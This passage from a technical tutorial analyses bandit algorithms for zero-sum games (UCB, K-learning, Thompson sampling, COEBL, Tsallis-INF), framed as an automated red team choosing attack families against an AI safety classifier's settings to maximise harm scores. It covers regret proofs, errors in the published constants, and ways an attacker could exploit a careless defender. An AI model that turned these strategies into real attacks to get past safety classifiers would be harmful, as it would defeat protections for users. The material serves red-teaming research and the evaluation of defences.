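1. For every pair, average the harm scores seen so far. An untried pair has an average of zero.
2. Add a bonus of √(2 ln(2*T*²*KL*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of times the pair has come up, or 1 if it never has. The result is the optimistic table *Ã*.
3. Find the mixed strategy with the best guarantee in that table. This is a linear program: choose probabilities *P*(*i*) and a number *v* so that *v* is as large as possible while Σ *P*(*i*) *Ã*(*i*, *j*), summed over the families, is at least *v* for every setting *j*.
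4. Draw an attack family from *P*, run the attack, and enter the score under the pair that came up.

A defender using the same method subtracts the bonus and looks for the mix that keeps the average harm lowest.

The bonus assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For any given number of trials, the chance that a raised entry still lies below the true average is then at most 1 in 2*T*²*KL*, which is so small that all the bounds almost certainly hold in every round. Without a bonus, an attacker could abandon a pair after one unlucky trial and never gather the data to correct the mistake.

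In the severe-and-mild game with 900 rounds, the bonus starts at 5.60 and falls to 3.96 after two trials. Suppose for simplicity that the scores carry no noise. In round 1 all four entries are 5.60, so every strategy has the same guarantee and the attacker may choose freely. Say it tries the severe family and meets setting S, which blocks it. The average is zero and the bonus for one trial equals the bonus for none, so nothing in the table changes. In round 2 the same pair comes up again. The table for round 3 is:

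| | Setting M | Setting S |
|---|---|---|
| Severe family | 5.60 | 3.96 |
| Mild family | 5.60 | 5.60 |

The mild family now guarantees 5.60, and giving the severe family any probability would lower that guarantee. The attacker therefore switches entirely to the mild family, and its only evidence for doing so is that the severe family has failed twice. If the defender stays on setting S, the mild attack scores 1/3 and its entry rises to 5.93. In round 4 the attacker can then put up to 17% of its probability back on the severe family without lowering its guarantee.

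These early tables are far from the real payoffs, and the distortion fades slowly. Suppose that by round 450 the four pairs have been played 50, 100, 100 and 200 times, the proportions that equilibrium play would produce, and that every average is exactly right.

| | Setting M | Setting S |
|---|---|---|
| Severe family | 0.67 + 0.79 = 1.46 | 0 + 0.56 = 0.56 |
| Mild family | 0 + 0.56 = 0.56 | 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.73 |

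The solution of this table uses the severe family with probability 0.16, although the equilibrium probability is 1/3. The severe family against setting M is the rarest pair and has the largest bonus, so the family looks more than twice as harmful there as it is. In this kind of game, the more harm a family does, the less an attacker uses it, so overrating the severe family leads the attacker to underuse it. A defender who knew this could stay on setting M and hold the average harm to 0.11, about half the value of the game. Maiti and colleagues use this effect to prove that UCB's Nash regret on this matrix can grow at least as fast as √*T*.

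### Why the attacker must see the classifier setting

An uninformed attacker cannot fill in the table, because it does not know which column a score belongs to. It could keep one average per attack family, but that average would shift whenever the defender changed its mix of settings, and a bonus based on the number of trials would not account for the shift.

The attacker can see the defender's setting but cannot control it. The defender can leave a setting unused indefinitely, and the entries in that column then keep their inflated starting values. Since the attacker's guarantee depends on the lowest column, a column of inflated entries usually has no effect on it. In practice, the attacker plans as if the defender will never use that setting, which does no harm as long as the defender doesn't. Once the defender starts using it, each use gives the attacker a score and brings the inflated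 entries down. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, keeps this device in a newer algorithm, which treats any pair with too few trials as if it had the maximum payoff.

### The regret bound

The proof that UCB has low Nash regret makes the same idea precise. As before, *P*ₜ and *Q*ₜ are the two sides' mixed strategies in round *t*, and *V* is the value of the true game.

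1. **Optimism.** With near certainty, no entry in the optimistic table is below the true average. Raising entries can only help the attacker, so the value of the optimistic game is at least *V*.
2. **Best response.** The attacker's strategy guarantees the optimistic value against every defender strategy, including the one in use. So *Ã*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ) is at least *V*, and the true average harm falls short of *V* by at most *Ã*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ) − *A*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ). This difference is the average amount by which the table overstates the pair that comes up.
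3. **Summing the bonuses.** The overstatement is about the size of the pair's bonus, which shrinks as 1/√*n*. Over *n* trials of one pair, the terms 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on add up to less than 2√*n*. The counts of all *KL* pairs add up to *T*, and the sum of their square roots is largest when the counts are equal. It is then √(*KLT*).

A round can therefore go badly only if the attacker was badly wrong about the pairs likely to come up, and the same round supplies data on one of them. O'Donoghue and colleagues put the total at no more than

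1 + 2√(*KLT* ln(2*KLT*²)).

It holds even against a defender who knows the payoff matrix and the attacker's current mix.

For 10 attack families, 10 classifier settings and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a bound of 9,741 on Nash regret. Nash regret cannot exceed 10,000 when average harms lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee rules out very little. The bound is weak because, with these numbers, a pair's bonus stays above 1, the top of the harm scale, until the pair has come up 48 times, and bringing all 100 pairs to that point takes 4,800 rounds.

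Even 9,741 is too low, because the published proof has two errors in its constants. It assumes that the optimistic estimate exceeds the true value by at most one bonus, but the measured average can itself be too high by up to one bonus, so the excess can reach two. It also takes the sum of the 1/√*n* terms to be at most √(2*n*), when the correct limit is 2√*n*. Correcting both errors multiplies the main term by about 2.8 and gives a bound of roughly 27,600, which is above the trivial bound for a run of 10,000 rounds. The corrected bound drops below the trivial one only at about 90,000 rounds. The corrections don't change the √*T* growth.

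Exp3's bound for the same 10 families and 10,000 rounds is 679. It limits external regret, so it limits Nash regret too. But it requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, whereas UCB's bound allows noise with a standard deviation as large as the whole scale. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a tighter tail bound applies and UCB can use half the bonus. This halves its regret bound, to 4,871 by the published formula or about 13,800 with the corrections. Exp3's bound is still less than a seventh of either figure, and the difference widens with each extra classifier setting, because UCB's bound grows with √*L* and Exp3's does not depend on *L*.

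A red team choosing by worst-case guarantees would therefore pick Exp3. But UCB can do far better than its worst-case bound when a few trials are enough to show that an attack family is not part of the equilibrium.

### K-learning, a Bayesian alternative

O'Donoghue and colleagues also adapted K-learning, an algorithm first developed for reinforcement learning. It begins with a prior distribution for every entry in the payoff matrix and updates it as scores arrive. If the updated distributions are normal and independent, then against a defender who uses setting *j* with probability *y*(*j*), attack family *i* gets the optimistic score

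Σ *y*(*j*) *μ*(*i*, *j*) + Σ *y*(*j*)² *σ*²(*i*, *j*)/(2*τ*),

where both sums run over the settings. Here *μ* and *σ*² are the current mean and variance of an entry, and *τ* is a positive number called the temperature. The attacker chooses each family with probability proportional to exp(score/*τ*). In every round the algorithm computes the *y* and *τ* that give the lowest optimistic estimate of the game's value, so neither needs tuning by hand.

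K-learning is deterministic in the same sense as UCB. Unlike UCB, it needs a prior but does not need to know the number of rounds in advance. Its regret bound, 2√(*KLT* ln *K* (1 + ln *T*)), applies to the average over games drawn from that prior, not to the worst game. For 10 families, 10 settings and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 9,697, which is as uninformative as UCB's. O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, later assigned every action its own temperature, which gives larger bonuses to actions that are unlikely to be chosen. They report that this can make a large difference in practice, although the regret bound is essentially the same.

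### Rock-paper-scissors

O'Donoghue and colleagues first compared the algorithms on rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. At equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is zero. The researchers added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each payoff, ran 1,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

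In self-play, each algorithm played against a copy of itself. Ordinary Nash regret is a poor measure of this, because one copy's losses are the other's gains. The paper instead adds up the absolute difference between the game's value and the average payoff in each round. UCB, K-learning and Thompson sampling kept this total low and moved fairly quickly towards the equilibrium. Exp3's total grew linearly, and its distance from the equilibrium levelled off without reaching zero.

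The regret proofs explain the difference. UCB's bound applies to each round. The attacker's shortfall is at most the overstatement in its own table, and the defender's is at most the error in its table, so the payoff can differ from the value in either direction only by as much as those errors allow. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves this and shows that the absolute total grows only as √*T*, up to logarithms, when both sides run UCB. Exp3's bound covers only the whole run, so two copies can cycle without violating it. The experiment measured only their current strategies, not their average strategies, which do converge, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also notes.

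The second opponent was a best responder, which is given the payoff matrix and the algorithm's mixed strategy in every round and picks the most damaging reply. Exp3 did slowly approach the equilibrium against this opponent, because any other strategy kept losing. UCB and K-learning again did well. Thompson sampling, which replaces the fixed bonus with random noise, lost heavily.

In the third test the algorithms played one another. Both UCB and K-learning beat Exp3, and UCB had a slight advantage over K-learning. The margins over Exp3 were on the order of ten points in 1,000 rounds, in a game where a player can win or lose a full point in a single round. Exp3 was at a disadvantage because it makes no use of its opponents' moves and because its standard settings assume payoffs between 0 and 1, whereas the payoffs in this test ran from −1 to 1 before any noise.

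### The robust bandit

O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran a less symmetrical test that is closer to red-teaming. In what they call a robust bandit problem, an action's payoff depends partly on an outcome that "nature" selects, such as a patient characteristic that doctors discover only after treatment. They generated a random game with 10 actions for the learner and 5 for nature, drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0.5. Nature drew its actions from a mixed strategy that changed at random every 50 rounds, regardless of what the learner did. The learner also played the same game against a best responder. Each test again had 1,000 rounds and 100 seeds.

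The comparison also included "naive" versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, which treat the game as an ordinary bandit problem. Naive UCB ignores what the opponent does. It keeps one average and one bonus per action and always plays the action with the highest sum of the two.

| Algorithm | Mean return, changing opponent | Returns below zero | Mean return, best responder | Returns below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
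| Naive UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100.0% |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 1.159 | 15.9% | −1.703 | 100.0% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| UCB for matrix games | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Thompson sampling for matrix games | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |

The paper presents these results as evidence of robustness, and stresses that K-learning had far fewer negative returns than the naive methods. A red-teamer would read the first column differently, because an occasional poor round matters little to a tester who can run another attack. Suppose the learner's actions are attack families, nature's actions are classifier settings, and the return is a harm score. Against a defender who changes settings without reacting to the attacks, the method that ignored the defender caused the most harm. On average it caused 28% more than UCB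 for matrix games, while Exp3 caused about 10% more than UCB.

Exp3 might have done even better with different settings. The version tested was the older one, which explores uniformly at a rate of √(*K* ln *K*/*t*) in round *t*, capped at 1. With 10 actions, this means that it chose uniformly at random, regardless of its weights, in about 28% of the rounds. If those choices earned around 0.5, the mean of the distribution from which the payoffs were drawn, then Exp3 averaged about 1.32 in the remaining rounds, slightly more than naive UCB's overall figure, though the true number depends on the matrix. O'Donoghue and colleagues doubted that any variant of Exp3 would do much better in practice, but they did not test one, and Neu's experiments had already found large differences between variants.

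The order reversed against the best responder. The naive methods had a negative return in every round, since an opponent who knows the next action can always choose the reply that gives it the worst outcome. K-learning had the highest mean return, followed by UCB for matrix games. The paper says that Exp3 had significantly more negative returns than the robust methods here. That is true of K-learning, but UCB's share of negative returns (18.8%) was nearly the same as Exp3's (19.5%), and UCB's advantage was its higher mean return. The tables give no error margins, and the text describes a single random game, so the smaller differences may not carry over to other matrices.

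### Exploiting a weak defender or securing the value

The reversal comes from the difference between external and Nash regret. Exp3 and the naive methods look for the action that scores best against the opponent's recent play, whereas UCB for matrix games and K-learning look for a mix of actions that would do well against any opponent. The two groups of methods find the same strategy only if the opponent plays well.

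In the severe-and-mild game, an attacker that always uses the severe family does 50% more harm than the equilibrium mix against the careless defender, who uses each setting half the time. If the defender then switches to setting S for good, that attacker scores nothing until it learns to use the mild family, while the equilibrium mix still earns 2/9. O'Donoghue and colleagues give a similar example with an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Exp3 learns to play rock every time and earns 0.4 per round, while UCB learns the equilibrium, which earns nothing but cannot be exploited if the opponent changes.

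UCB will not learn to exploit the defender, even with more data, because it never estimates how often the defender uses each setting. It records the defender's moves only to assign scores to the right matrix entries.

The behaviour a red team wants depends on the defender it is preparing for. A deployed classifier whose configuration changes on a release schedule resembles the changing opponent, and a tester who ignores the game can find more harm per attack. But the finding may last only until the settings next change, because a high score partly reflects the defender's poor choice of settings. The best responder is stronger than any real defender, because no developer knows both the full payoff matrix and the attacker's current probabilities. A company that watches for attacks and adjusts its classifier falls between the two opponents in the experiment.

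*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows how to exploit a weak opponent at almost no risk. The player begins with its equilibrium strategy and gives a very small weight to an Exp3-style learner. Whenever the equilibrium strategy's estimated performance falls far enough behind that of the best fixed strategy, the player restarts the learner with twice the weight. In expectation, the player earns at most one point less over the whole run than the equilibrium strategy would have. Its regret against the best fixed strategy still grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires the equilibrium strategy to use every action with at least some probability *δ*, and the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/*δ*.

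A red team using this method must know its equilibrium strategy at the start, which means learning the payoff matrix first, for instance with UCB. The method also moves away from equilibrium very slowly. In the severe-and-mild game with 900 rounds, the learner starts with a weight of less than 1%, and the first doubling requires an estimated shortfall of about 212 points. The attacker can gain only 100 points of extra harm from the careless defender in the entire run, so it would normally stay close to equilibrium until the end.

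## Thompson sampling and COEBL: adding random noise to the estimates

UCB uses a fixed formula to raise every uncertain entry of the payoff matrix. Thompson sampling, named for a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, replaces each uncertain entry with a random guess. In a matrix game, each round has four steps.

1. For every pair of attack family and classifier setting, work out the posterior distribution, which shows how likely each possible average harm score is, given the data so far. With normal noise of standard deviation *σ* and no prior knowledge, this is a normal distribution around the measured average. Its standard deviation is *σ*/√*n* after *n* trials.
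2. Draw one value at random from each distribution. Together the draws make up a complete sampled matrix.
3. Find the mixed strategy with the best guarantee in the sampled matrix, using the same linear program as UCB.
4. Draw an attack family from that strategy, run the attack, and update the distribution for the pair that came up.

Thompson sampling usually gives untested attacks much lower estimates than UCB does. In the 900-round example, UCB's bonus was always 5.6 of these standard deviations, so an attack looked worth trying until the data had almost ruled it out. A Thompson draw is above the measured average only half the time, and more than two standard deviations above it about once in 44 draws. This works well in ordinary bandit problems, where the method's regret grows only as log *T*, but in a game an opponent can exploit the draws that are too low.

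### A classifier setting the defender never uses

O'Donoghue and colleagues constructed a two-by-two game in which Thompson sampling never stops losing. One entry, *r*, is either 1 or −1, and the sampler's prior gives both values equal probability. The sampler is given the other entries, which are 0, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to every entry and halving the result turns the entries into harm scores.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
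|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1 or 0 (unknown) | 1/2 |
| Family B | 1/2 | 0 |

In red-teaming terms, the attacker has never seen family A used against setting 1. It knows only that the attack either always succeeds or always fails against that setting.

Suppose it always succeeds. Then family A guarantees an average harm of 1/2, and the defender can hold the harm to 1/2 by staying on setting 2. This is a pure equilibrium, so a well-informed defender never uses setting 1.

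In each round the sampler draws either 1 or 0 for the unknown entry. If it draws 1, family A looks better than family B against both settings, and the attacker uses family A. If it draws 0, each family seems to work against only one setting, and the attacker's best mix is 50:50. The attacker therefore uses family B in a quarter of all rounds. Each of those attacks scores nothing against setting 2, whereas family A would have averaged 1/2, so the sampler loses a full point on the original scale. Over 12,000 attacks, it wastes about 3,000 and causes a total harm of 4,500 instead of 6,000.

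More rounds do not help, because the pair of actions that would resolve the attacker's uncertainty is never played. In an ordinary bandit problem, a player can learn about an action by trying it. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with no opponent, Thompson sampling has high regret only in rounds that also give it information about the best action. In this game, the attacker repeatedly incurs the same regret without learning anything.

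Setting 2 is the defender's best choice, so the defender does not have to know the attacker's probabilities or plan a trap. A developer could have the same effect by keeping an old classifier configuration on file without ever deploying it, because the sampler would go on hedging against it. K-learning also never learns the value of *r*, but it always chooses family A in this game and has zero regret.

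### Self-play when nobody hides an entry

O'Donoghue and colleagues noted that their counterexample did not rule out good results in self-play, and in their rock-paper-scissors test Thompson sampling did well against a copy of itself. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that a version of Thompson sampling does well in self-play. In this version, one learner controls both sides. It plays every pair of actions once, then samples one matrix per round and has both players use that matrix's equilibrium.

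For any game with a unique equilibrium, the total equilibrium gap over all rounds grows on average no faster than √*T*. If the equilibrium is pure, the total grows only as log *T*. The proof has to show that the learner keeps gathering useful data although nothing forces it to explore. However few trials the learner has had, each round has at least a fixed chance that the sampled matrix is close to the true one wherever accuracy matters. When that happens, both sides play close to the true equilibrium, and each pair of moves that the equilibrium uses has a reasonable chance of being played. The counts therefore keep growing, and the errors shrink as 1/√*n*. Neither side can prevent an entry from being tried, because the same learner chooses the moves for both.

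Abe and colleagues also found the exact constant in front of √*T*, which depends only on the noise and the equilibrium probabilities. For the severe-and-mild game it is about 4.8*σ*. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the total gap over 10,000 rounds would be about 96, or about 0.01 per round.

Their experiments covered six games, including random ones with 25 and 50 actions per player, with 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. Thompson sampling finished with a smaller average gap than UCB in all six. It also beat Hait and colleagues' algorithm, although the two were close in the game whose equilibrium mixes every action. One of the six games had several equilibria, which the theorem does not cover.

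A company testing its own classifier can use this method if it runs both the attacker and the defender and pools their data, but an outside tester facing a defender with its own aims cannot rely on the result.

### Taking the highest of several draws

One remedy for low draws is to draw several times and keep the highest value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, do this for each entry and then clip the result to between 0 and 1.

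If the attacker takes seven draws in the game with the unknown entry, it underestimates family A only when all seven come out as 0, which happens in one round out of 128 on average. As a result, it uses family B in one round out of 256 overall and wastes about 47 of 12,000 attacks instead of 3,000. With any fixed number of draws, the number of wasted attacks still grows in proportion to *T*, so longer runs need more draws. Li and colleagues call the estimates sufficiently optimistic if the chance of an underestimate is at most of order 1/√*T*. UCB meets this condition, and so does optimistic Thompson sampling with enough draws, but plain Thompson sampling does not.

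Their algorithms also choose moves differently from the methods described so far. After each round, the attacker sees which classifier setting was on and computes an optimistic score for every attack family against that setting. It then passes these scores to a learning rule designed for players who see every score. One such rule, Hedge, uses the same exponential weights as Exp3 but needs no importance weighting. Another, regret matching, picks each attack family with probability proportional to how much more it would have earned than the attacker's actual choices, and ignores families that would have earned less. The aim is low external regret, so these attackers try to exploit a weak defender.

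Li and colleagues give their own example of how plain Thompson sampling can fail. Each of two families scores 1 against a different setting and slightly less, 1 − Δ, against the other's. An attacker using plain Thompson sampling with regret matching can settle on one family for good. The defender always makes the most damaging reply, so it chooses the setting where that family scores 1 − Δ. The other family would score 1 there, but the attacker has never tried it, and its guesses for that score centre on 0. With Δ = 0.1 and an assumed noise variance of 0.1, the paper gives a chance of at least 54% that the attacker stays stuck forever. Taking the highest of many draws makes it likely that the untried family will eventually look better.

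In random games with up to 100 actions and 10 million rounds, the optimistic sampling algorithms converged faster than their UCB counterparts, both in self-play and against a best responder. In a simulated contest between a radar and a jammer, optimistic sampling needed 31% as many samples as UCB to reach the same average regret when both used Hedge, and 25% as many when both used regret matching. Each comparison changes only the estimates and keeps the learning rule the same, so it is fairly good evidence for random estimates. It does not completely isolate the effect of randomness, because the highest of several draws generally raises an entry by a different amount than UCB's bonus does.

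Li and colleagues also repeated the robust bandit test with the changing opponent. Optimistic sampling with Hedge had a mean return of 1.55 and a negative return 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.24 and 19.4% for Exp3. In the earlier version of this test, UCB for matrix games had avoided negative returns but had a lower mean than Exp3. An attacker that sees the defender's settings may not face that trade-off, because it can use the settings both to fill in the payoff matrix and to learn how the defender tends to play.

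### COEBL step by step

*Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, 2025) presents Competitive Co-evolutionary Bandit Learning (COEBL), an algorithm that combines UCB's bonus with random noise. Lin describes it in evolutionary terms, with noise that "mutates" the payoff estimates and a "selection" step that keeps the fitter strategy. Suppose each side has *m* actions. The attacker starts with equal probabilities, and each round goes as follows.

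1. For every pair, take the average score so far and add a bonus of √(*c* ln(2*T*²*m*²)/(*n* + 1)), where *c* is a constant and *n* is the number of trials, counted as 1 if there have been none.
2. Add normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1/*n*.
3. Solve the linear program for the mix with the best guarantee in this noisy table.
4. Compare the new mix with the previous round's mix, using the same noisy table. Switch only if the new mix has a strictly better guarantee.
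5. Draw an attack family, run the attack, and record the score and the pair that came up.

Like UCB, COEBL needs informed feedback.

Step 4 has almost no effect. The new mix is by definition the best one for the current table, so the old mix can at most tie with it. Because the noise is continuous, the table has a single best mix with probability one, and a tie then means the two mixes are identical. Apart from rounding errors in the solver, COEBL is therefore UCB for matrix games with a different bonus and added noise.

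Lin's theorem states that for *c* ≥ 8 and *T* ≥ 2*m*², the Nash regret against any opponent is at most

2√(2*cTm*² ln(2*T*²*m*²)).

With *c* = 8, this bound is four times UCB's published bound and grows with *T* at the same rate. For four actions per player, it is not useful until about 24,000 rounds, because before then it exceeds the number of rounds.

### A mistake in the proof and how to repair it

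Lin's proof follows the one for UCB, which limits the attacker's shortfall in a round to the average amount by which the table overstates the pair that comes up. In COEBL this overstatement includes a noise term,

Σ *P*(*i*) *Q*(*j*) *z*(*i*, *j*)/*n*(*i*, *j*),

where *P* and *Q* are the two players' strategies and each *z* is a standard normal draw. The proof sets the average of this term to zero because each *z* averages zero.

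That would be correct if the attacker chose *P* before drawing the noise, but it chooses *P* afterwards and favours families with high draws. Suppose there are two untried families and one classifier setting. Both families have the same bonus, so the attacker picks the one with the higher draw. The higher of two standard normal draws averages 0.56, not zero.

The theorem can be repaired by adding a term that grows more slowly than √*T*.

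- The noise term in a round is at most the largest draw in the table, ignoring its sign, times the average of 1/*n* for the pair that comes up.
- Over *T* rounds and *m*² entries, the largest draw averages at most √(2 ln(2*Tm*²)).
- The values of 1/*n* for a single pair add up to 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is at most 2 + ln *T*. For all pairs together the sum is at most *m*²(2 + ln *T*). O'Donoghue and colleagues use a similar counting argument for K-learning.

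The noise therefore adds at most *m*²(2 + ln *T*)√(2 ln(2*Tm*²)) to the regret. For a fixed number of actions, this grows only as a power of ln *T*. With four actions and 3,000 rounds, it is about 770, a tenth of the main bound of 7,735. The proof also repeats one of the errors in UCB's published proof, but this error affects only the constant.

### Rock-paper-scissors and two larger games

Lin compared COEBL with UCB, Exp3 and the variant of Exp3-IX that Cai, Wei and colleagues designed to make the latest strategies converge. Each test had 50 runs of up to 3,000 rounds, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

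In rock-paper-scissors self-play, COEBL and UCB both approached the equilibrium faster than Exp3-IX, while Exp3 moved away from it. When the algorithms played one another, COEBL clearly beat Exp3 and Exp3-IX. Its average lead over UCB after round 2,000 was between 5 and 10 points.

It is hard to say how much of that lead chance could explain. Lin's formula for regret uses the noisy scores, but the plots probably show average payoffs, as those of O'Donoghue and colleagues did, which would make the lead more reliable. If they used the noisy scores, chance alone would typically shift a 50-run average by about eight points at round 2,000, and the lead would mean very little. The same noise would also make the self-play measure grow by at least 0.8 points per round for every algorithm, but Lin reports slower-than-linear growth.

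The other two games are much larger. In DIAGONAL, each player picks a string of *n* zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins a point. In BIGGERNUMBER, the strings are read as binary numbers, and the player with the larger number wins. In both games the string of all ones is the only equilibrium choice. Lin tested strings of two to seven digits, which give each player between 4 and 128 actions.

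COEBL beat every other algorithm at every game size. Its average lead ranged from about 16 to 390 points in DIAGONAL and from about 8 to 351 in BIGGERNUMBER. In self-play, it reached the equilibrium with 4 or 8 actions in DIAGONAL and with 4, 8 or 16 in BIGGERNUMBER, but not in larger games. None of the other algorithms reached it at any size.

These failures are not surprising, because 64 actions per player give 4,096 pairs, more than the number of rounds, and 128 give 16,384. The theorem does not apply at those sizes, because it requires at least 2*m*² rounds. A red team with long lists of attacks and settings would face the same shortage of data. In DIAGONAL with 16 actions, COEBL got close to the equilibrium when it played against UCB, although neither algorithm did so in self-play. The opponent's choices determine which entries a player sees, so a change of opponent can change what the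 player learns.

### How much of the gain came from randomness

Lin concludes that randomised optimism is more robust than deterministic optimism. The experiments can't establish this, because COEBL's bonus differed from UCB's in more than its randomness. In DIAGONAL and BIGGERNUMBER, Lin set *c* to 8. With four actions and 3,000 rounds, the two algorithms added the following amounts to each entry:

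| Trials of the pair | UCB's bonus | COEBL's bonus | Standard deviation of COEBL's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6.24 | 8.83 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 3.76 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.01 |

After 100 trials, COEBL's bonus is twice UCB's and more than 100 times the standard deviation of COEBL's noise. Testing the effect of randomness would require a version of UCB with the same large bonus and no noise, which Lin did not run.

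It isn't obvious that the larger bonus helped, though. Bonuses shrink as 1/√*n*, so with a doubled bonus an attacker needs about four times as many trials before it drops a poor attack. By itself this should have slowed COEBL down in games with a single best action. Some of the gain may therefore come from the noise, most likely in the early rounds, when it is large.

COEBL may do better than UCB because its noise breaks ties. UCB gives every untried pair the same value, so many strategies can look equally good, and the choice among them depends on how the linear-program solver resolves ties. In a game with more pairs than rounds, this could affect the whole run. In Lin's games the best action also comes last in the list, so a solver that picked early entries would have put UCB at a disadvantage. COEBL's noise gives every untried pair a different value, which makes the choice random. UCB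 with random tie-breaking might do as well, which would be easy to test.

Rock-paper-scissors comes closer to isolating the effect of the noise. Lin set *c* to 2 there, which makes the two bonuses almost equal after 100 trials (0.612 for COEBL and 0.615 for UCB). This is also the game where COEBL's lead over UCB was small. The bonuses still differ at the start (4.35 for COEBL and 6.15 for UCB), so COEBL's smaller early bonus could account for the lead. The regret theorem does not cover this setting, because it requires *c* to be at least 8.

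The victories over Exp3 and Exp3-IX say little about randomness, because those algorithms also choose at random and have less information to work with.

Thompson sampling would have been the most informative comparison, since it adds noise without a bonus. Lin left it out, partly because O'Donoghue and colleagues had already found that UCB performed better. But their evidence came mainly from tests against a best responder, and Lin tested only self-play and matches between learning algorithms. Abe and colleagues later found that Thompson sampling beat UCB in all six of their self-play games. Lin excluded optimistic Thompson sampling because Li and colleagues had designed it for external regret. That is not a good reason, because one can measure the Nash regret of any algorithm, and Nash regret is never larger than external regret.

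Lin also did not test COEBL against a best responder, the kind of opponent that exposed Thompson sampling's weakness. The claim that COEBL resists exploitation therefore depends on the theorem, but for runs as short as Lin's, the theorem's bound exceeds the maximum possible regret.

### Is determinism crucial?

O'Donoghue and colleagues write that the determinism of UCB's bounds is "crucial to prevent exploitation by the opponent". Lin replies that whether optimism is deterministic or random is "not necessarily critical" to the regret guarantee. The disagreement largely disappears if one asks instead whether the estimates stay at or above the true averages in nearly every round.

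| Method | Noise in the estimates | Optimistic in nearly every round | Regret against an opponent who hides entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB for matrix games | No | Yes | At most about √*T* |
| Plain Thompson sampling | Yes | No | Can grow in proportion to *T* |
| Optimistic Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes, with enough draws | At most about √*T* |
| COEBL with *c* ≥ 8 | Yes | Yes | At most about √*T* |

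The game with the unknown entry shows that deterministic estimates are not enough to prevent losses. An attacker that always assumed the entry was 0 would use family B in half of all rounds and lose twice as much as Thompson sampling, while one that always assumed 1 would lose nothing. Thompson sampling switches between these assumptions and loses only when it assumes 0, the pessimistic value.

O'Donoghue and colleagues similarly explain that the sampler is sometimes pessimistic and that an informed opponent can exploit it in those rounds. In a later paper, O'Donoghue and Lattimore drop the emphasis on determinism. They define a set of "optimistic" strategies, prove regret bounds for every algorithm that stays inside the set, and show that Thompson sampling always stays inside it in ordinary bandit problems but can leave it in zero-sum games.

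In a game of realistic size, plain Thompson sampling is pessimistic about at least one pair of attack family and classifier setting in almost every round. With 30 attack families and four classifier settings, it draws 120 values, and the chance that none falls below its measured average is 1 in 2¹²⁰. Many of these low draws do no harm, and in self-play the learner soon corrects the ones that do. But low draws cause lasting losses when an opponent can prevent the relevant pair from being played.

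COEBL shows that an algorithm can add noise to its estimates and still have a guarantee. But its noise shrinks as 1/*n* and its bonus only as 1/√*n*, so the algorithm is almost deterministic for any pair that has come up often. Optimistic Thompson sampling is a stronger test of whether noise is compatible with a guarantee, because its estimates keep varying by an amount comparable to the remaining uncertainty, and it still has a √*T* guarantee.

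## How the payoff matrix decides which method learns faster

The guarantees for Exp3, UCB and COEBL all grow as √*T*, up to logarithms, so they don't show which method suits a particular red-teaming problem. They cover the hardest payoff matrix, in which two attacks differ by so little that a whole run is barely enough to tell them apart. Most matrices are easier. Suppose the classifier has only one setting and one attack family scores Δ less than the best. Ruling it out takes on the order of (log *T*)/Δ² trials, and each trial loses Δ, so the total loss is on the order of (log *T*)/Δ. For a fixed matrix and a long enough run, this gap-dependent bound is far smaller than √*T*. However, a game has several kinds of gap, and different algorithms are sensitive to different ones.

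### Tsallis-INF

Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin published in 2021, is an uninformed method that works like Exp3 except for the formula that sets its probabilities. If *L*(*i*) is the total estimated loss of family *i*, Exp3 makes its probability proportional to exp(−*ηL*(*i*)), whereas in round *t* Tsallis-INF uses

*p*(*i*) = 4*t*/(*L*(*i*) + *c*)²,

where *c* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

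In a rough calculation for Tsallis-INF, a family that loses Δ more per round than the best one is about Δ*t* behind after *t* rounds, so its probability of being chosen is about 4/(Δ²*t*). Summed over *T* rounds, this gives about (4 ln *T*)/Δ² trials, the order needed to rule the family out. Exp3, with its learning rate tuned for *T* rounds, tries the same family on the order of √*T*/Δ times, which adds about √*T* to its regret however large the gap is. Tsallis-INF also has a worst-case guarantee that, with *K* families and scores between 0 and 1, its external regret is at most 4√(*KT*) + 1 against any defender.

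Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, studied self-play in which both sides run Tsallis-INF. If the game has a unique pure equilibrium, each side's external regret grows only as log *T*. The constant depends on two sets of gaps:

- the row gap of an attack family is the harm the attacker gives up by switching to it while the defender stays on its equilibrium setting;
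- the column gap of a classifier setting is the extra harm the defender allows by switching to it while the attacker stays on its equilibrium family.

The bound is the sum of 1/gap over both sets, times log *T*. Each side learns about as fast as it would in an ordinary bandit problem against an opponent who always played the equilibrium. The paper also proves that no reasonable algorithm, even one that controls both players, can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

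The severe-and-mild game has no pure equilibrium, but the variant in which setting S stops the severe family only partly does have one:

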